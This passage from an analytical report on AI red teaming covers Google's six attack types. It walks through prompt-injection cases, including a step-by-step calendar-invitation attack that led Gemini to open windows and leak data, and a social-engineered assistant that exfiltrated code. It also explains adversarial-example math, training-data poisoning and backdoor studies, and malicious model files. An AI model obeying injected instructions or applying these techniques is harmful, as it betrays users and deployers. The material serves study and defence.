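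The success rate is also hard to interpret unless we know what the model is connected to. Fabian and Rosenblatt point out that most security problems appear only once a model can act. At a 5% success rate, an attacker might get an embarrassing answer from a chatbot without tools, but an agent that controls a front door only has to be fooled once to unlock it. The product also determines how many tries the attacker gets. An attacker can easily send 50 emails, while 50 login attempts may lock the account.

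### The attack narrative and the repair

After an exercise, the team writes an attack narrative, an account of how the attack unfolded and what it could have done. It goes to the detection and response teams, the owners of the targeted system and Google's leadership. The narrative shows how flaws that might each look minor work together. In the fictional case, a criminal group uses a novelty lamp, a reused password and a model that too many people can edit to switch off a safety filter. If the team reported them separately, the three flaws would probably sit in different queues.

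Fabian told Help Net Security that Google applies the lessons to every product that could benefit, not just the one the team attacked. He also said that Google doesn't launch a feature if it can't do so safely. This suggests that a serious finding could hold up a release, though he didn't say who would decide or give an example.

The first repairs to the upload filter would be conventional. Google could restore a clean copy of the model, reduce the number of people who can change it, and check before each use that nobody has altered the file. Other findings are harder to address because no one yet knows how to fix the underlying weakness. Fabian said that in those cases the team works with Google's researchers on new defences, and that a vivid narrative helps win attention and funding for this research.

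The team should attack again after the repair. For a conventional flaw, repeating the old exploit once or twice may be enough, but prompt attacks need far more repetition. If the tries are independent, a tester needs about 300 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. That result applies only to the attack the tester repeated.

### How rare real attacks are

In March 2026 Fabian and Rosenblatt used the "fortunate rarity (so far)" of real-world attacks on AI as an argument for red teaming. Conventional defences draw on long records of past break-ins, but defenders of AI have few to learn from, so they have to stage their own attacks.

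A month earlier, in February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had similarly reported no direct attacks on leading AI models by the most capable hacking groups, although the group had seen frequent attempts to copy models by collecting their answers.

The edition Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 8 September 2026 makes "rarity" harder to defend. Much of it concerns the criminal group UNC6780, or TeamPCP, which attacks the tools that programmers use. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes how the group's malware plants files in the hidden folders of AI coding assistants, where they blend in with a developer's ordinary files. The group also steals credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. In the second quarter of the year, spies and extortion gangs increasingly targeted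 companies' private AI research and models, including those of companies outside the AI industry. According to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, underground prices for stolen AI access more than doubled in 2026.

Mandiant adds that UNC6780 used prompt injection against coding assistants and security scanners built on language models. In March, the month Fabian's remark appeared, Mandiant was responding to numerous break-ins linked to the group.

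The two accounts partly cover different things. Stealing a password to an AI service is ordinary theft, and Fabian may not have counted it as an attack on AI. Injecting instructions into a coding assistant is clearly such an attack, and it is one of the six tactics his team simulates. Neither account gives a total, so they don't show how common these attacks are, but they suggest that the AI Red Team now has more real cases to imitate than in 2023.

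Many of the September findings are about attacks that use AI, whatever the target. CyberInsider reports that one criminal used a group of agents to set up and launch a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. Google's analysts said at the time that they had not seen anyone use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws entirely without human help.

Ten weeks later they reported something close to it. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compares widely used software before and after each security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it. Because the vendor has already fixed these flaws, the victims would mostly be people who were slow to update. Even so, a red team that had planned its autumn exercises around human-led intrusions would have had to revise its attacker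 profile before the end of the year.

### What Mandiant finds at other companies

A different team, at Mandiant, also attacks other companies' AI systems for paying clients. The results aren't direct evidence about Google's products, but they show what an attack on a working agent looks like in more detail than Fabian has given for any exercise on Google's AI.

*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises the testing results in Mandiant's September 2026 report. In those tests, prompt injection remained one of the main ways into companies' AI systems, along with badly set file permissions and weak access controls.

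In one assessment, the testers targeted an internal AI assistant that managed a company's code and the automated system for building and releasing it. They told the assistant it was part of an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a repository they controlled on GitHub, a public site for storing code. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so nothing stopped the assistant from copying sensitive internal code to the testers' account.

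As in social engineering, the testers told a plausible story to an assistant that had legitimate access, and the assistant carried out the rest of the attack. They didn't need to break the network controls, because the company had approved all of GitHub when it probably meant to approve only its own account there. Testing the model alone might have shown that it could be fooled, but not that the company's code could be sent outside the company. One assessment isn't enough to tell how many companies have the same weakness.

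### What outsiders cannot check

Fabian's public accounts from 2023 to 2026 contain no full report of an AI Red Team exercise, no count of the exercises run, and no figure for the share of findings Google has fixed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the team runs exercises, how hard those exercises are, or whether product teams act on the narratives they receive.

The criticism applies to much of the industry. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues studied the red teaming of generative AI through 26 interviews and three public events. They ask who should take part in such tests, how organisations should use the results and whose interests the tests protect, though they don't examine Google's team. They treat public oversight of the findings as a form of accountability that still has to be built. They observe that even at public events, outsiders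 can only test systems a company has already built and have no say in those still under development. The public has even less involvement when a company runs the exercise internally and doesn't publish the results.

Singh and colleagues write that a US presidential order of October 2023 required developers of foundation models, the large models that underlie many products, to red-team those models and share the results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

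Fabian gave no reason for declining to discuss specific exercises, but there are good ones. A full account of an attack could almost serve as instructions for repeating it. Fabian and Crisp acknowledge that some attacks have no simple fix, so those instructions might keep working long after publication. The comparison with the defenders' records may be even more sensitive because it lists what they failed to notice. An intruder who knew how Google marks its exercises could also try to disguise a real attack as an exercise.

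These reasons justify withholding details, but they are much weaker for overall figures. An attacker would gain little from knowing how many exercises Google ran last year or what share of the findings it fixed within three months. Google has published exercise counts for its separate Content Adversarial Red Team, so it evidently doesn't consider all such figures dangerous. The case for secrecy is also weaker once Google has fixed a flaw. Google told the plasma globe story on YouTube ten years after the event, and it could do the same for an old attack on a model.

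Fabian favours openness about methods. He said on Swiss Cyber Security Days Talk that he wouldn't trust any one company to solve these problems, and that industry, government and universities need to work on them together. Google could be open about results too, without publishing anything an attacker could use. It already has an outside assessment of Google Cloud's AI against NIST's framework, and it could let an assessor read the attack narratives in confidence and report how many of the flaws Google had fixed.

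## Attacks through what a model reads: prompt attacks and adversarial examples

The six attacks on Google's 2023 list require very different kinds of access. Prompt attacks and adversarial examples are among the easier ones, because the attacker works through material that the model takes in during normal use. For example, an attacker can try to mislead a phishing filter just by sending an email, whereas altering a model's weights requires access to the file that holds them, which usually means breaking into a company.

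### The six attacks and how Google chose them

| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attack | Puts instructions in a language model's input | A way to get text in front of the model |
| Adversarial example | Alters an input slightly so that a model misreads it | A way to submit the input, and usually a copy of the model or a similar one |
| Training data extraction | Gets a model to repeat text from its training data | Permission to query the model |
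| Exfiltration | Copies the model's file, or trains an imitation on its answers | A break-in, or a great many queries |
| Data poisoning | Changes the examples a model learns from | Access to the training data, or to a website that supplies it |
| Backdoor | Changes a model so that a trigger sets off chosen behaviour | Access to the model, or a victim who downloads an altered one |

Fabian and Crisp write that Google picked these six as the most relevant and realistic for real-world adversaries. It based the choice on threat intelligence and on more than a decade of building AI systems. They don't name any attacks that Google considered and left out.

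They also point readers to ATLAS, a much longer catalogue from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue lists the methods of ordinary hackers, and ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, ATLAS grew from 66 techniques to 84 in the autumn of 2025, with 42 case studies. Much of the new material concerns agents. Zenity, a security company, helped add 14 techniques and sub-techniques, including "context poisoning", in which an attacker manipulates the material that an agent's model uses. MITRE (2026) has since published guidance on imitating attacks against AI systems, and its first scenarios include prompt injection.

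A defender can use ATLAS to look for gaps, while a red team can use Google's six attack types to decide where to spend its time. MITRE has moved a little towards Google's concern with realism. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains that each technique is now graded by the evidence for it, with "feasible" meaning that it has worked in a research or academic setting.

In March 2026 Fabian and Rosenblatt named the same six attacks, although they say the team refines its list as capabilities and threats change. The categories are so broad that the attacks within them can change a lot while the list stays the same. "Prompt attacks", for example, includes both a student cheating a grammar checker and a stranger opening someone's windows through a calendar invitation.

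### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Fabian and Crisp give the example of a grammar checker built to provide students with immediate feedback. The developer writes a prompt that tells the model to act as an English professor and gives six sample sentences, each marked "correct" or "incorrect". The software adds the student's sentence at the end, and the model labels it in the same way. A clever student adds an instruction after the sentence to answer "correct" regardless of what came before.

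The developer sees this prompt as separate parts with different authority, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). The developer can put markers around the student's sentence and tell the model to ignore any orders between them, but the markers are also text, and the student can type a convincing imitation of the closing one. Training can make a model much more likely to follow the developer than the student, but an attacker can still look for wording that overcomes this training.

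In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier calls prompt injection "a fundamental property of current LLM technology". He argues that nobody can block these attacks as a class, and that a solution will require new basic science.

The student carries out a direct prompt attack by typing the instruction into the application. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in something the model will read while working for somebody else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea five months before Google published its list. The paper compared letting a model read untrusted text to running a stranger's program, since either may give the stranger control of the machine.

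Greshake and colleagues described several ways to deliver the instructions. An attacker can plant them on a web page and wait for a model to retrieve it, send them by email, or trick users into pasting them into a chatbot. A short instruction can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which leaves less for a filter to detect. The researchers tested the web page route on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. They found that text invisible to the user could steer the model.

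The attack on the phishing filter, an instruction hidden in white text, is an indirect case. Fabian and Crisp add that the phisher doesn't need to know how the filter works and loses nothing if the instruction fails. The attack is therefore worth trying even if it very rarely works. The damage is limited, however, because both the filter and the grammar checker can only output one of two labels.

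### What one calendar invitation could do

An attacker can do far more damage through an agent than through a filter with two labels. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked only their own accounts to test how much an attacker could do through Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. They assumed an attacker with no special expertise in attacking AI, who needed only the victim's email address and a way to send something to it. Depending on the victim's settings, Google Calendar may add an invitation before the victim has accepted it.

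A typical attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker sends a meeting invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The victim asks Gemini about the week's meetings. A calendar agent fetches the titles and passes them to the orchestrator, the model that plans the work and assigns it to agents.
3. The orchestrator takes the title for an instruction, which tells it to wait until the victim uses some everyday expression.
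4. The victim thanks Gemini for the list. The orchestrator then calls a different agent, such as the one that controls appliances in the victim's home.

Google had tried to prevent this kind of escalation by stopping its agents from calling one another and keeping each agent's working material private. But each agent had to report its results to the orchestrator, which could call all of them. The attacker's text reached the orchestrator in an ordinary report about meetings.

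With variations on this method, the researchers opened windows, switched on a boiler, deleted a calendar event and streamed video of the user through Zoom. They also estimated the user's location from an internet address, and sent meeting titles and the subject of an email to a server they controlled. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android.

Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of 14 scenarios by combining the harm from each attack with its likelihood, a method adapted from the car industry.

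| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a self-spreading worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive messages, switching on a boiler, switching on lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

The paper rates 73% of the threats "high" or above, but its list gives 10 of 14, or 71%. The researchers may have counted the video attack twice, since they carried it out by both invitation and email. That would make it 11 of 15, or 73%. They describe no experiment of their own for the phishing, worm and disinformation scenarios. For disinformation, they rely on an earlier demonstration by another researcher.

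The likelihood ratings need more caution because they don't measure how often an attack works. Nassi and colleagues score six factors from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks, and take the average. Most of their attacks get 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge of the target, 3 for preparation time and 2 for the user's involvement. The average is 15/6 = 2.5, which counts as "very likely". An attack that anyone could attempt from a laptop would get the same score whether it succeeded once in a hundred attempts or every time. The study is strong evidence that these attacks were possible and required few resources in early 2025, but much weaker evidence about how many users an attacker would have compromised.

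The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to build defences, and the paper came out in August. By then Google had extended the requirement that users confirm risky actions, improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It says it tested these changes by repeating the original attacks with many variations. Google's statement calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working products.

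Nassi and colleagues also estimated how much good defences would help. They judged that an attacker would then need an expert, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of work. This lowers the average score to about 1.17, just within the "unlikely" category, as the next category starts at 1.2. These scores are forecasts, and Google's defences were not identical to those the researchers had in mind.

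### Later disclosures

Other researchers soon found more routes of attack. TechNadu's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exfiltrated Private Data via Calendar Invites* mentions December 2025 reports of a flaw in Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI that exposed data from Gmail, Docs and Calendar.

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed another attack through calendar invitations, this time with the instructions in the description field. Gemini created a new calendar event and wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into it (Dataconomy, 2026). In many companies' set-ups the attacker could then read the event. Google's separate model for detecting malicious prompts missed the attack because the instructions looked harmless. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that Google had dealt with the flaw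 before Miggo disclosed it.

Or Yair, one of the three researchers behind the invitation study, used phone notifications to get around Google's newer defences. On Android, Gemini can read and answer notifications from apps such as WhatsApp. According to The Hacker News (2026), a hostile message could make Gemini present a fake message from the user's boss, start a Zoom call or alter its long-term memory, even with no malicious app on the phone. Yair published the work on 3 June 2026, after Google had patched the flaw. Nobody has found evidence that criminals exploited it. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* says Google fixed it by improving the classifiers that check content on its servers.

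Outsiders disclosed all of these flaws, which show that the defences Google built after the first study left other routes of attack open. The disclosures don't show how much Google's red teams miss, because its own testers may have found many more flaws that it never published.

### Google's defences against prompt attacks

Besides the input and output checks that SAIF recommends, Fabian and Crisp suggested in 2023 that attacks such as these may require several layers of security models. Google (2025) described a fuller set of defences for Gemini in June of that year. The first is model hardening, in which Google trains Gemini on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. Google then adds five layers around the model:

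- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files, and remove them before Gemini answers.
- Extra text around the prompt reminds Gemini to do the user's task and ignore other instructions.
- A filter blocks images from outside addresses and removes suspicious links, which could otherwise carry private data to an attacker.
- Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
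- A notice tells the user when Google has stopped an attack.

Hardening and reminders make the model less likely to obey an attacker, but they rely on the same model judging the text correctly. Classifiers check the text separately but can make the same mistake, as the Miggo attack showed. Google can't simply make them stricter, because plenty of innocent text contains prompt injections, and a strict classifier would block a security researcher's ordinary email. When Google searched public web pages for such attacks in 2026, many of the matches came from research papers, educational posts and security articles.

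The other layers depend less on judgement. A link filter works even after an attacker has fooled the model, but it only stops data that leaves through a link, and Miggo's attack used a calendar event. Asking the user to confirm actions would have kept the windows closed in the 2025 study, provided that the user read the question before agreeing. Designers also have to decide in advance which actions are risky enough to need confirmation, and creating a calendar event doesn't look risky.

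Adding layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks independently, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. But an attacker would choose a politely worded request that looks like normal office work, which may get past both the model and the classifier and may not call for any action that needs confirmation.

Willison has criticised Google's work on filters for a similar reason, arguing that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" in security. An attacker who finds an attack the filter misses can send it to thousands of people with almost no extra effort. His verdict is fair if the filter is the only thing protecting private data from a stranger's text, but too harsh if it is one layer among several, since it still takes up the attacker's time and adds to the risk of discovery.

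Google now describes prompt injection as a problem that requires continuous work. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Adam Gavish (2026), of Google's security team for generative AI, writes that it isn't something "you 'solve' and move on". Gavish describes a cycle in which Google collects new attacks from its human and automated red teams, outside researchers and public reports. It reproduces each attack, records it in a catalogue and generates variants of it. Google uses some of the variants to retrain its classifiers and holds back others to test them.

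Retraining takes time, so Google also has defences it can change with a simple configuration update, such as rules about which tools an agent may use in sequence and patterns that block specific wording. A pattern can stop a known attack quickly, but an attacker may get around it by rephrasing.

Gavish's team measures each improvement by running simulated attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with the defence switched on and then off. This design is sensible because it tests the whole product. DeepMind has published attack rates for Gemini models, but Gavish gives none for Workspace's combined defences, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the layers add.

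### How many attackers use it

SecurityWeek reports that Google's analysts searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known prompt injection patterns and used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. They found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, attempts to influence search results, helpful guidance for AI systems and some malicious attacks. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, only a small number were attempts to make an AI system send data to somebody. The analysts saw few signs of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were not yet using them at scale.

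That is reassuring about public web pages, but the search couldn't cover private emails, invitations or notifications, the channels that researchers used against Gemini. It also left out social media and relied on patterns that Google already knew. Meanwhile, at least one criminal group, UNC6780, had used prompt injection against programmers' tools.

### Adversarial examples

Unlike a prompt attack, which uses language that a person could read and understand, an adversarial example may look entirely ordinary to a person. Fabian and Crisp define it as an input that produces a consistent but highly unexpected output, such as a photo of a dog that a model labels a cat. Similarly, a person may hear one sentence in a recording that a model transcribes as completely different text.

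In one of their examples, a website compares users' photos with a list of celebrities and features any match in a gallery. An attacker wants to appear there and has the open-source version of the website's model. The attacker takes a self-portrait and adds what looks like faint noise, calculated with the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇x L(θ, x, y))

- x is the original input, here the brightness values of the photo, and x' is the altered version.
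- θ stands for the model's weights.
- y is the correct label.
- L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Training lowers it, and the attack raises it.
- ∇x L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each brightness value, it gives the direction and rate at which a small change would alter the loss.
- sign keeps only the direction, +1 or −1 (or 0 if the value makes no difference).
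- ε (epsilon) is the size of the change to each value.

The attacker thus changes every value by the same small amount, in whichever direction makes the model more wrong. This version of the method pushes the photo away from its correct label, but not toward any particular new one. To pass for a particular celebrity, the attacker would replace y with that celebrity's label and subtract the change, which lowers the loss for the false answer.

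A simple linear model shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose a filter multiplies each of a photo's 1,000 input values by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, adds the results to get a score, and blocks the photo if the score is above zero. With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each value that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and together they lower it by 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. A photo that scored 2.5 now scores −2.5, and the filter lets it through.

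Random noise of the same size would barely change the score. If the attacker raised or lowered each value by 0.1 at random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.005 × √1,000, or 0.16. The calculated noise is about 30 times as effective because every change moves the score in the same direction. This is why a model can work well on blurred or grainy photos and still fail against an attacker.

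Larger inputs make the attack easier to hide. With 100,000 values and weights of the same size, a change of 0.001 to each value would also move the score by 5. Real image models aren't linear, and their weights vary, but many are roughly linear over very small changes, which is enough for the method to work.

### Attacking a model through a substitute

The formula requires the model's weights, which companies often keep secret. In Fabian and Crisp's next example, a social network uses a private model to block unsafe photos. The attacker makes adversarial examples for a surrogate, a different model that does a similar job, and tries several on the network until one gets past the filter. Fabian and Crisp say that attacks transfer "reasonably well" between models.

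Transfer works because models that learn the same task from similar data often rely on similar features. In the linear case, suppose the surrogate's weights have the same signs as the real filter's for 800 of the 1,000 values and opposite signs for the other 200. The attacker's noise then lowers the real score by 800 × 0.005 and raises it by 200 × 0.005, for a net drop of 3. That still takes the photo's score from 2.5 to −0.5. If only half the signs matched, the changes would cancel out and the attack would fail.

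Secrecy therefore makes the attack less reliable but doesn't prevent it. It also forces the attacker to test photos on the real service, where a burst of nearly identical uploads might attract attention.

The harm from fooling a classifier depends on what the classifier is used for. Mislabeling someone as a celebrity in a photo gallery does little harm, but fooling a photo filter could expose other users to harmful images.

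### Multimodal models

Models such as Gemini accept images and sound as well as text, so the two kinds of attack can be combined. An attacker can put readable instructions in a picture, which is simply another way to deliver a prompt attack. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues constructed an example of a prompt hidden in an image. An attacker can also calculate noise that makes the model respond as if it had read an instruction. The method is the same as before, except that the loss measures how far the model's answer is from the text the attacker wants. Nassi and colleagues cite earlier studies that encoded prompts in images and audio.

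To craft an adversarial example against Gemini, whose weights are secret, an attacker would need a surrogate model or many queries. The attackers in the calendar and notification disclosures needed neither, because they could write their instructions as text. As long as text instructions work, few attackers have a reason to compute adversarial noise. Fabian and Rosenblatt list adversarial examples among the attacks their team simulates, but they describe no case involving Gemini. The threat to current multimodal products is hard to judge from what Google has published.

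Adversarial examples, the older threat to classifiers, may matter more now that Google uses classifiers to protect Gemini from prompt injection. An attacker who could build a good surrogate for one of these classifiers could use it to search for wording that gets past the classifier and that Gemini still obeys. Nassi and colleagues recommend adding simple fixed rules partly because such rules are less vulnerable to attacks designed for machine learning.

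Fabian and Crisp suggest no defence specific to adversarial examples. The input checks they recommend in general catch little here, because the altered photo is a valid image. In adversarial training, a developer adds altered inputs with the correct labels to the training data. This makes the model more resistant to those kinds of change, but an attacker can calculate a new change against the retrained model or a surrogate for it. Layering several models means an attacker has to fool all of them, but if the models learned from similar data, an example that transfers from a surrogate to one of them may well transfer to the others.

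## Attacks on training data and model files: poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning and backdoors change what a model has learned, whereas prompt attacks and adversarial examples leave the model unchanged. An attacker can make this change months in advance and later exploit it with only a chosen word or mark.

### Two ways to get a good grade

Fabian and Crisp illustrate both attacks with a language model that developers have fine-tuned to grade students' essays. In the backdoor version, the developers have protected the model against prompt injection but forgotten to restrict access to it. A student finds the model and trains it for a few more rounds, until it gives the best grade to any essay containing the word "Serendipity". In the data poisoning version, the student edits the training essays, adding "Serendipity" to every one that received the best grade. When the developers train the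 model on these essays, they unknowingly teach it the same rule.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 essays, 100 of which received the best grade, and five of the others already contain "Serendipity". After the student's edit, 100 of the 105 essays with the word (95%) have the best grade, compared with 10% of all essays. A model trained on this data would learn to treat the word as a strong sign of quality.

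A teacher who checked the poisoned set would find every grade correct, because the student added the word only to essays that deserved their marks. But this also makes the attack less certain to work, because the quality of the writing also predicts those grades and the model may learn to rely on the word only a little. By fine-tuning the model directly, the student can train it on terrible essays that contain the word and have the best grade, so that only the word accounts for the grade. Fabian and Crisp report no test of either version.

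A backdoor inserted directly into a model disappears if the developers replace that model with a clean one, but poisoned data affects every retrained model until someone cleans the data.

An attacker can also reach a model from outside the company:

| What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs | Is a break-in necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model | Permission to alter its weights | Yes, except for an insider or a model left unprotected |
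| The company's own training data | Permission to edit the data | Yes, except for an insider |
| Web pages the company will collect | A website, or a page that accepts comments | No |
| A model or dataset that others download | An account on a sharing site | No |

The AI Red Team needs the traditional Red Team's help when an attack requires a break-in, as in Fabian's fictional case of the upload filter. Machine-learning specialists could prepare the other two attacks alone. But leaving poisoned pages on the public web would probably break the team's rules, because other companies' crawlers might collect them. The team could instead add the pages to a private copy of the collected data.

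### Buying part of a training set

Many papers had examined what poisoned data does to a model before *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker would get that data into a training set. Five of the nine researchers worked at Google or Google DeepMind.

Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a web address and caption for each image. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

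They examined ten datasets: seven of captioned images, including four from the LAION project, and three older ones of faces. These four show the range:

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 could buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
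| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is 40,000 images. New datasets are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000.

The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the incoming requests. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but returned an error message each time.

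To measure the effect on a model, the team replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of cases. In another test, they made a safety filter label a chosen harmless image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. An attacker can't edit the captions in the published list, so the team had to pick domains whose captions already suited the attack. Buying all of those domains would have cost at most $1,000.

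Fabian and Crisp use the 0.01% figure in an example about politics. An attacker buys expired domains that once carried articles about a politician and fills them with praise, so that a language model trained on the web always describes that person favorably. This goes further than the evidence, because the figure comes from work on models that match images with captions. Carlini and colleagues did not test whether the same share of poisoned data would change how a language model describes anyone.

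They also described an attack on Wikipedia, which is used to train many language models. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on copies of the site that Wikipedia makes twice a month. The copying process takes articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given page and edit the page shortly before. The edit stays in the copy even after a volunteer removes it from the site. The researchers estimated from past editing records that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and noted that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this at that scale.

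Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used expired domains this way. One domain in one of the datasets looked suspicious, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

As a defence, they proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Six of the ten datasets now include these. Checking the hashes stops the attack, but it also excludes every image that a website has merely resized or recompressed. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. For a general crawl of the web, maintainers have no trusted original to compare with.

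### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to express the attacker's task as the percentage of training data that had to be poisoned. This implied that larger models were safer, because they learn from more text and 0.01% of it is more pages. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

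The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

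The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.01% of that data, it would have taken 26 million tokens, or roughly 15,500 documents of the same length.

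The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained a trigger, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The main result concerns a very simple behaviour in fairly small models, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In its own account of the study, Anthropic says that getting any particular page into a training set is a bigger problem for attackers than the number of documents, and that an attacker who could guarantee one page could make it longer.

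### The follow-up studies of 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the web text used to pretrain three small models, then post-trained the models on only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choice.

The backdoor survived. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. Those figures are for a trigger that could occur naturally in a victim's own request. When the trigger was an unusual string that the attacker would have to place in front of the agent, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never misbehaved and did as well as clean models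 on ordinary tests, so a routine evaluation would not have detected the backdoor.

However, 0.1% of that training set was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the unusual string, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues had needed, and the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full dose. These are single training runs, but they suggest that 250 documents are not enough to teach a model behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish. The rise with model size is more worrying, since the largest commercial models are far bigger than any of the models tested.

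Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that about 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant one during fine-tuning, with a success rate above 90%, but that further clean training on people's preferred answers deactivated it. Souly and colleagues likewise found that more clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Nobody has explained which backdoors last, so a developer can't count on later training to remove a backdoor.

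*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) stud

ies the obstacle that Anthropic had pointed to. An attacker may not need to own a website, because many sites let strangers post in public discussions. Graf and colleagues developed a way to estimate how much of this discussion text remains after developers crawl and filter the web, and concluded that poisoning by this route is feasible.

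### Code hidden in a model file

A backdoor can also be ordinary malicious software. As Fabian and Crisp explain, many developers store a model as a call graph, a plan of the operations the computer should perform. An attacker who edits the file can add operations that have nothing to do with the model. Python's pickle format, for years the usual way to save models built with the PyTorch toolkit, has a similar weakness. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. Loading the file runs the instructions, so the attack can succeed before the victim uses the model.

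In Fabian and Crisp's example, an attacker uploads a model to GitHub that supposedly rates the photos on a hard drive by how attractive they are. Anyone who loads it also installs the attacker's malware. The model may rate photos well, so the victim has no reason to suspect it. If the victim works at a company, the attacker now has access to a computer inside its network, much as Google's Red Team did with the plasma globe.

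Safetensors, a safer format created by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, stores only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged, with no instructions to run. Recent versions of PyTorch also block calls to arbitrary functions by default when loading a file. Fabian and Crisp warn that AI software is complex enough to contain memory bugs, which an attacker could still exploit with a file that holds no code.

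Malicious models have already appeared in public collections. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 on Hugging Face, including one that opened a connection that let an outsider control the victim's computer. Some of the models may have been researchers' experiments. *Position*, a 2025 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, states that attackers have exploited weaknesses in the supply of open models.

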